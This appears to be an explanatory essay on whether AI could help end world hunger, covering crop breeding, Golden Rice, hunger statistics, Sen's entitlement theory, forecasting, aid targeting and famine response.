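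Many African farmers grew crops that the early programmes had ignored. Scientists in rich countries had studied wheat, rice and maize for decades, so breeders of those crops could start with excellent plants. There were few high-yielding varieties of sorghum and millet until the 1980s, and of most root crops until even later.

The other requirements were also missing. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa irrigate only about 4 per cent of their cropland, compared with well over a third in Asia, and they still use much less fertiliser, partly because bad roads make it expensive. Growing conditions vary so much across the continent that one variety rarely suits a large area, as the new wheats suited the plains of northern India. More thinking could have produced better sorghum sooner, but the region would still have lacked irrigation canals.

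The Green Revolution did serious environmental harm in Asia. Crops take up only about half the nitrogen farmers apply, and much of the rest pollutes rivers or escapes as nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Satellite measurements suggest that north-western India lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008, mostly to irrigation. Farmers also abandoned many traditional varieties, whose genes breeders may need later. But Gollin and colleagues find that higher yields reduced the total area of farmland, which probably spared some forest.

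### Hopes for a second Green Revolution

Amodei gives food only a short paragraph in his 2024 essay. He expects AI to find more improvements of the kind that raised yields in the 20th century, such as better fertilisers, pesticides and genetic engineering, and to make supply chains more efficient. He doesn't estimate how much yields would rise or how soon.

In January 2025, 153 winners of the Nobel Prize and the World Food Prize called for ambitious crop research in an open letter, announced in the World Food Prize Foundation's *More Than 150 Nobel And World Food Prize Laureates* (2025). They warned that the world was "not even close" to meeting future needs, with 700 million people already hungry and another 1.5 billion to feed by 2050. European Scientist's *A historic call to action against a global food crisis by 2050* reports that one signatory, Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the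 African Development Bank, said farm productivity in low-income countries must nearly double by 2050 but would probably rise by less than half. Doubling in 25 years requires growth of 2.8 per cent a year, while rising by half requires 1.6 per cent. The difference, 1.2 percentage points a year, is about as much as the Green Revolution added for its most successful crops.

The laureates' proposals include better photosynthesis in wheat and rice, food made from microbes and fungi, and cereals that fix their own nitrogen, Chemistry World reported. Bacteria in the roots of beans already turn nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use. Researchers could try to make cereals host such bacteria, or put the bacteria's nitrogen-fixing enzyme into the cereals' own cells. But oxygen destroys the enzyme, and leaves produce oxygen. The reaction also uses so much energy that the plant might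 produce less grain.

Crops that make their own nitrogen are probably the best case for AI in farming. The problem is scientifically very hard, so more intelligence could help a lot, and success would remove one of the obstacles that held Africa back. A farmer whose maize made its own nitrogen would need less credit and depend less on a road to the fertiliser depot. Similarly, the smallpox vaccine was easier to deliver because it survived without refrigeration. But the laureates were asking for money to start research meant to produce results over 25 years, and a plant that works in a greenhouse may still do badly in a field.

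Máximo Torero, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that farm robotics and AI were still expensive and tended to favour larger farms. Robots also work best with uniform crops, so they could further reduce genetic diversity.

### The parts of breeding that AI can shorten

Breeders estimate their progress with a simple formula:

gain per year = i × r × σ ÷ L

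Here i measures how strictly breeders select, r is how accurately they judge each plant's genetic value (from 0 to 1), σ is how much that value varies among the plants, and L is the number of years from one round of crosses to the next.

Suppose σ is 4 per cent of yield and breeders keep the best 5 per cent of plants, which makes i about 2.06. If they judge plants in field trials, r might be 0.8 and each cycle might take five years, so yields rise by about 1.3 per cent a year. If a model predicts yield from a seedling's DNA, r might be only 0.5, but a cycle could take two years, so yields rise faster despite the lower accuracy, by about 2.1 per cent a year. A perfect model, with r equal to 1 and the same two-year cycle, would raise the gain to 4.1 per cent a year, about three times the rate with field trials.

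Prediction of this kind has already worked in animals. In 2009, American dairy breeders began choosing young bulls by their DNA instead of waiting to see how much milk the bulls' daughters gave. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that yearly genetic gains in milk production then rose by 50 to 100 per cent. The predictions relied on ordinary statistics rather than modern AI.

AI can also suggest which parents to cross and which genes to edit. Editing is attractive because the breeder can leave the rest of a good variety unchanged. But every model has to be trained on field measurements, and its predictions get worse as repeated crossing produces plants unlike those in the training data.

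The remaining steps depend on how fast plants grow. After a cross, each generation of self-fertilisation halves the share of mixed gene pairs, so six generations reduce it to under 2 per cent, and the plants then breed nearly true. That takes six years outdoors at one generation a year, but about one year if breeders grow spring wheat under lamps for 22 hours a day. If the cross takes a year, field trials three and multiplying the seed two, the lamps cut the whole process from 12 years to seven without AI.

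Field trials are the hardest step to shorten. Breeders can plant a new wheat at 100 sites at once, but if no drought comes that year, they won't know how well it survives one. A cross that an AI system recommended in 2025 would normally be years from farmers' fields at the end of 2026, so breeders can't yet tell from ordinary harvests whether the newest systems recommend better parent plants. The right test is to grow varieties bred from those recommendations beside conventional ones for several seasons.

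### Golden Rice, ready but not planted

The need for permission can also delay a crop. Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children each year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Scientists announced Golden Rice in 2000, but it was far from ready. A version published in 2005 contained up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, and IRRI later had to switch lines because the one it was testing yielded too little. The Philippine Rice Research Institute applied to run field trials in February 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted the rice as safe to eat in 2018. The Philippines approved it as food in December 2019 and for farmers to grow in July 2021, according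 to USDA's *Philippines First in World to Approve Golden Rice for Propagation* (2021).

In April 2024 the appeals court revoked the planting permit, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the rice's environmental effects, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision in December 2025, almost nine years after the application for field trials. AI might have shortened the 17 years before that application, when scientists were still improving the rice, but no amount of evidence can provide full certainty.

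The researcher Abi Olvera estimates that the delay has killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) blames the environmental group Greenpeace and its allies for more than two decades of obstruction. They can't be to blame for the early years, when nobody had a good enough rice to plant. Any such estimate depends on how many farmers would have grown the rice and how many children would have eaten it instead of getting vitamin A from capsules.

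Other engineered crops have faced fewer obstacles. The Philippines approved a rice with extra iron and zinc for planting in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA, which promotes such crops, reports that the official evaluations take 35 to 40 working days, while the whole safety assessment takes 10 to 14 years, so speeding up the evaluations would save little time. Loosening the rules may not last either. In July 2026, the High Court ruled that England's lighter regulations for gene-edited crops were unlawful because officials had misadvised the minister (The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*).

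Amodei partly answers this. He expects most people to accept a useful technology when they can choose for themselves, and thinks collective political decisions are the real obstacle. Golden Rice fits this description well because the court decided for every farmer in the country. MASIPAG, a Philippine farmers' network that opposes engineered rice, argues that poverty and falling real wages cause malnutrition and that governments should address those instead of relying on "techno-fixes" (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*). Poverty explains much of today's hunger, but a family too poor to buy vegetables could still benefit from more nutritious rice if it cost the same as ordinary rice.

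## Hunger where there is enough food

More nutritious rice would help a family that already has enough to eat, but hundreds of millions of people do not get enough food, even though the world's farmers grow more than enough for everyone. Whether AI could end hunger therefore depends less on larger harvests than on what keeps food from reaching the people who need it.

### Two ways of counting the hungry

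Undernourishment, one of the UN's two measures of hunger, is a chronic condition in which a person regularly gets too little food energy for a normal, active life. About 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, were undernourished in 2025, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026), which summarises the yearly assessment by five UN agencies. That was 43 million fewer than in 2022 but 61 million more than in 2019, according to Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026). Africa now has more undernourished people than Asia, 309 million against 292 million, although Asia's population is about three times as large.

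To estimate how many people are hungry, statisticians work out how much food energy each country has per person, use household surveys to judge how unequally people share it, and calculate how many get less than the minimum they need. The true number for 2025 could be anywhere from 608 to 696 million. The drop of 14 million since 2024 is small compared with that range, but three yearly falls in a row are stronger evidence of a real decline.

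Acute food insecurity is a shortage severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods now. The UN-backed Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) grades it from 1 to 5. Families in Phase 3, "crisis", may still be eating enough, but only by selling things they need to earn a living. Phase 5 means starvation and death. In 2025 about 266 million people in 47 countries and territories were in Phase 3 or worse, and 1.4 million of them were in Phase 5, according to Food Security Portal's *Recurring shocks and persistent structural vulnerabilities are making food crises more protracted* (2026). Many of the 266 million are also undernourished, so that figure can't be added to the total for undernourishment.

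An area is classified as being in famine when at least a fifth of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills at least two people in every 10,000 each day, or 20 a day in a city of 100,000.

The IPC confirmed famine in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in November 2025 (UN News' *Famine tightens grip on Sudan, with civilians trapped and aid blocked* (2025)). It had already confirmed famine in part of Gaza that year. In February 2026 it reported child malnutrition above the famine threshold in two more Sudanese districts (Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World's Worst Hunger Crisis* (2026)), though malnutrition is only one of the three conditions for famine. By October, surveys in two camps in South Darfur had found 38 and 30.8 per cent of children acutely malnourished, but the IPC's review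 committee had too little data for a full analysis (UN News' *Sudan* (2026)). In late November, UN food agencies identified a risk of famine in 13 areas of Sudan through January 2027 (allAfrica).

Hunger in Gaza has eased since the October 2025 ceasefire let in more aid, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026). Two thirds of Gaza's people were still expected to be in Phase 3 or worse in the second half of 2026.

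### A kilogram of grain a day for everyone

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast in December that the world's farmers would harvest about 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2026. That is about a kilogram per day, or roughly 3,400 kilocalories, for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. An average person needs about 2,350. Much of the grain feeds animals or becomes fuel, but FAO's food accounts for recent years still show nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day available from all foods, before waste in shops and homes.

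If each of the 645 million undernourished people lacked 300 kilocalories a day, about 21 million tonnes of grain a year would make up the shortfall, or 0.7 per cent of the harvest. FAO expects the world's cereal stocks to reach a record 979.9 million tonnes, according to *Küresel gıda fiyatları Kasım'da üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*, an article in the Turkish magazine Capital. The increase in stocks is largely wheat that Russia and Ukraine are struggling to export, according to FAO (2026).

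People can get enough calories and still not have a healthy diet, which cost an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025, adjusted for price differences between countries. About 2.69 billion people couldn't afford it, fewer than in 2021. The cost had risen by 24 per cent since then, so many people's incomes must have grown faster than food prices, but affordability got worse in Africa.

More productive crops would have a limited effect on these prices. WHO estimates that 70 to 75 per cent of what consumers pay for food goes to processing, transport, selling and other steps after the farm. If AI halved the cost of growing food and farmers passed on the whole saving, shoppers would pay only 12.5 to 15 per cent less. Better logistics could reduce the other costs, and AI may be able to help with that too.

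### War, weather and the price of fertiliser

The yearly report on food crises assigns each affected country one main cause.

| Main cause in 2025 | Countries and territories | People acutely short of food | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 19 | 147.4 million | 56% |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 million | 33% |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 million | 11% |

Listing one cause per country makes the causes look more separate than they are. Sudan is at war, but drought also covers more than half of the country, and the price of sorghum, a staple grain there, more than doubled in the year to August. Poverty has no row of its own because it mostly determines who suffers from the other causes, as a rich household can buy expensive grain or leave.

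Two shocks in 2026 added to these problems. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States later blockaded Iranian ports. The Middle East supplies around 30 per cent of the world's fertiliser exports. Máximo Torero, an economist at FAO, said in *Strait of Hormuz disruptions may boost food inflation* (Erkul and Seker, 2026) that the price of urea, the most widely traded nitrogen fertiliser, had risen by 55 per cent by June. He explained that stocks from the previous harvest were holding food prices down, but that smaller harvests would push them up later.

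So far the effect on world food prices has been limited. In November FAO's food price index was 5.4 per cent higher than a year before and well below its record of March 2022. Poor importing countries have had a much harder time. Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's effort to get fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz, said that 45 million people could fall into acute food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons. He asked for five fertiliser ships a day and said the UN could get them moving within seven to ten days, but it still needed permission from the US and Iran (Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026)).

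The other shock is El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall around the world. The UN agencies think this one could push 49 million more people into acute food insecurity by the end of 2027. In parts of Central America, farmers have already lost over three quarters of a harvest.

The long-term forecast has changed less. Before the war, the UN agencies projected 503 million undernourished people in 2030. They now expect 511 to 522 million, depending on how long the disruption lasts, though neither figure accounts for the effects of El Niño.

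### How people starve without a collapse in supply

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known explanation of why people go hungry where there is enough food in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). A person's entitlements, in Sen's terms, are everything they could legally get by growing it, trading labour or possessions for it, or receiving it from the state. People starve when their entitlements don't include enough food. This can happen to a farmer whose crop fails, but also to a barber after a normal harvest, if worried customers stop paying for haircuts or if grain prices rise while the price of a haircut stays the same.

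Sen's main example is Bengal, then part of British India, where famine killed two to three million people from 1943 onwards. He calculated that Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food grain available in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and 13 per cent more than in 1941, when there was no famine.

Prices had changed far more. The official inquiry recorded that a maund of rice, about 37 kilograms, cost 13 to 14 rupees in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. A labourer whose daily wage bought three kilograms of rice in December could buy only 1.1 kilograms in August if his wage stayed the same. Sen blamed heavy wartime spending, which drove up prices, followed by panic buying and speculation. Workers in Calcutta's industries got subsidised food, but farm labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen did not, and they died in the greatest numbers.

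Other scholars doubt the 5 per cent figure. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on bad crop statistics and greatly underestimated the shortage. Officials had often estimated harvests by eye. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger cited records from two rice research stations, where a fungal disease had destroyed much of the crop in late 1942. Two stations are a small sample for a province of 60 million people, but their figures were measured. Cormac Ó Gráda, an economic historian, also thinks the shortage was real, partly because officials who searched for hoarded rice in 1943 found little. He puts most of the blame on the British authorities, who prioritised the war over importing grain.

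If Sen was right about supply, giving labourers money early in 1943 could have saved most of them. Cash alone would have helped much less if his critics were right, because the labourers would have been bidding for too little rice. Bengal would also have needed imports, and a rice that resisted the fungus might have prevented part of the disaster. Sen accepted that supply matters, since a shortage can raise prices. He also had cases that depend less on the Bengal statistics, such as the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, which came in a year when more food was available per person than in the years just before or after it.

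### Telling farmers when the rain will come

AI can help farmers prepare for the rains by forecasting when they will arrive. An Indian farmer who sows before the monsoon has properly arrived may lose the seed in a dry spell, and one who waits too long loses part of the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined models including Google's NeuralGCM. The rains started early that year and then stalled for weeks, and the forecasts had predicted the pause. This is encouraging, but one season is not enough to show how reliable the forecasts will be over many years.

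A randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues (2024) gives better evidence of how farmers use such information. It offered some farmers in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana a forecast of the monsoon's arrival more than a month ahead. Those who learned the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land. Those who got good news spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs.

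The forecast in the trial didn't come from a modern AI model, so the result applies to forecasts in general. It also fits Sen's theory better than it fits the idea that larger harvests reduce hunger. A farmer who plants less in a bad year may produce less food and still be better off, because he can buy grain with the money he would have spent on a failed crop.

Aid agencies can also use forecasts to decide when to send money. In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households in Bangladesh, shortly before a forecast flood reached its peak. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that got nothing. The researchers couldn't assign the payments at random, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomized trial.

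WFP did the same before this year's El Niño, spending over $14 million to support half a million people in six countries, or about $28 each. WFP says a dollar spent early can save three to seven dollars in losses and later aid (UN News' *Strengthening El Niño to push 49 million more people into acute hunger* (2026)). Even at half the lower figure, acting early saves more than it costs. Yet a joint plan by WFP and FAO to protect nine million people was $125 million short in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Conflicts, El Nino worsening hunger* (2026).

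### Finding the poorest by phone

Agencies that give out cash have to decide who gets it, but many poor countries have no reliable list of their poorest citizens. Togo faced this problem in 2020, when Covid-19 restrictions cost many people their income. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes the solution. Software first used satellite images and other data to find the poorest districts. The researchers then surveyed thousands of people by phone about their living standards and trained a model to estimate poverty from phone use, such as how often people called and how much credit they bought. The programme paid people the model estimated were living on less than $1.25 a day.

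The phone model wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than a method that simply chose poor regions, but it still missed roughly half of the people it was meant to find. A complete register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one, and building it during a pandemic would have taken too long.

Speed was probably the bigger benefit, since people could enrol and receive money by phone within minutes. In a later randomised study, Aiken and colleagues found that the money also gave recipients more secure access to food and improved their mental health. The researchers found these improvements by asking people, but couldn't detect them in phone data, although similar data had been good at telling richer people from poorer ones. An agency that relied only on phone data might wrongly conclude that its aid had failed.

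### Somalia was warned

Famines develop over months, and analysts can usually see them coming by watching rainfall, food prices and wages. The United States set up FEWS NET, a network for this purpose, in 1985. AI can improve these predictions. Ananth Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a system on 11.2 million news articles about countries with food shortages, and found that signals in the text improved predictions for individual districts up to 12 months ahead.

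In Somalia in 2011, the problem was a slow response to warnings, not a lack of prediction. FEWS NET and a UN unit began warning of a crisis in August 2010, issued dozens of bulletins and briefings, and in March 2011 said that famine was possible if the next rains failed. The rains did fail, but large amounts of money arrived only after the UN declared famine on 20 July, eleven months after the first warnings. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that about 258,000 people died because of the crisis, around half of them children under five. Roughly half of the deaths came before the declaration.

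Donors had reasons for waiting, but not good enough ones. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the famine area and had forced out WFP. American officials feared that aid would end up with the group, and charities could have been prosecuted under anti-terrorism laws if it did. An earlier or more accurate forecast would not have changed any of this.

Warnings sometimes do work. In 2022, after several failed rainy seasons, analysts again predicted famine in parts of Somalia. This time donors sent far more money beforehand, and no area met the conditions for famine. Even so, the drought caused an estimated 43,000 extra deaths that year.

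The more recent record is worse. Since 2022, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Yemen and parts of Nigeria have repeatedly been at the agencies' highest level of warning. Funding for food and nutrition aid in those five places fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. In 2025, FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, told donors that "the world's early warning systems work", according to allAfrica. By the end of October that year, donors had provided $10.5 billion of the $29 billion needed for the people most at risk worldwide.

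AI may also soon have less data, because budget cuts and fighting have reduced the surveys these warnings depend on, especially among refugees. Satellites can show that crops have failed in North Darfur, but people still have to measure children to find out how many are malnourished.

### What ending hunger would cost

In 2020 the research project Ceres2030 estimated that an extra $33 billion a year would end hunger by 2030, with $14 billion from donors and $19 billion from the affected countries. It counted hunger as ended once no more than 3 per cent of people were undernourished. That same year, Joachim von Braun and colleagues put the cost at $39 billion to $50 billion a year. Other published estimates range from $7 billion to $265 billion, mainly because some cover only investment in farming while others include roads, schools or cash for poor families.

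These estimates are out of date because governments didn't spend the money, so a programme starting now would have to achieve more in less time to meet the same deadline. But they are still useful for scale. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, and $33 billion is 1.2 per cent of that.

Sceptics about AI take such figures as proof that hunger persists for political reasons. WFP's executive director, Luke Lindberg, said in November that it was "not a problem of operational ability" but a question of political courage. The food policy group IPES-Food calls today's hunger "a failure of political choices" in *UN Hunger Report 2026* (2026), and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asks for political will in UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). Agencies that depend on donations have an obvious reason to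 say this, but events in Sudan support their claim. The United States provided nearly 44 per cent of Sudan's aid in 2024, and when it stopped paying, about 80 per cent of the neighbourhood kitchens had to close for lack of money rather than technology.

### Could growth do what aid has not?

The sceptics are right about hunger as a whole only if political obstacles cause most of it and new technology would leave those obstacles in place. This is nearly true of famine, but less true of chronic hunger, much of which occurs in countries at peace. In China, the undernourished share of the population fell from about a quarter around 1990 to less than 2.5 per cent now, mainly because poor people's incomes rose. Foreign aid had little to do with it. Politics mattered there too, since the government had first allowed farmers to work for their own profit, but the progress did not depend on donors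 agreeing to feed China every year.

Optimists hope that AI can bring that kind of growth elsewhere. Someone who lives on $3 a day and spends 60 per cent of it on food has $1.80 a day for food, but a healthy diet costs $4.28. If food prices and the 60 per cent stay the same, that person's income has to grow to almost 2.4 times its current level to cover the diet. This takes 29 years if income grows by 3 per cent a year, nine years at 10 per cent, and just under five at 20 per cent, the rate in Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries.

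For this argument to hold, poor people's own incomes have to rise. Rapid growth of the world economy is not enough, and is itself uncertain because of weak links. By Sen's reasoning, AI could make some people hungrier in a richer world. A labourer who has nothing to sell but work loses the means to buy food if machines do the work for less, unless food gets cheaper just as fast or the state pays the difference. Governments could tax the gains and hand out cash, which software like Togo's would make easier, but they would have to want to do it.

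Optimists also argue that political will needn't grow if feeding people gets cheaper. A government that won't spend $100 to feed a stranger might spend $40. This is reasonable, and better forecasts and targeting are already reducing the cost per person helped. But in the five worst-affected places, aid would have to become about two and a half times as efficient just to make up for the cuts between 2022 and 2025.

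Greater efficiency also can't get food into a besieged city. The Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia, surrounded El Fasher for more than 500 days, and people inside ate leaves and animal feed. Aid agencies knew where they were and what they needed. AI would have helped them only by ending the siege, and Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace in the way he expects it to advance health.
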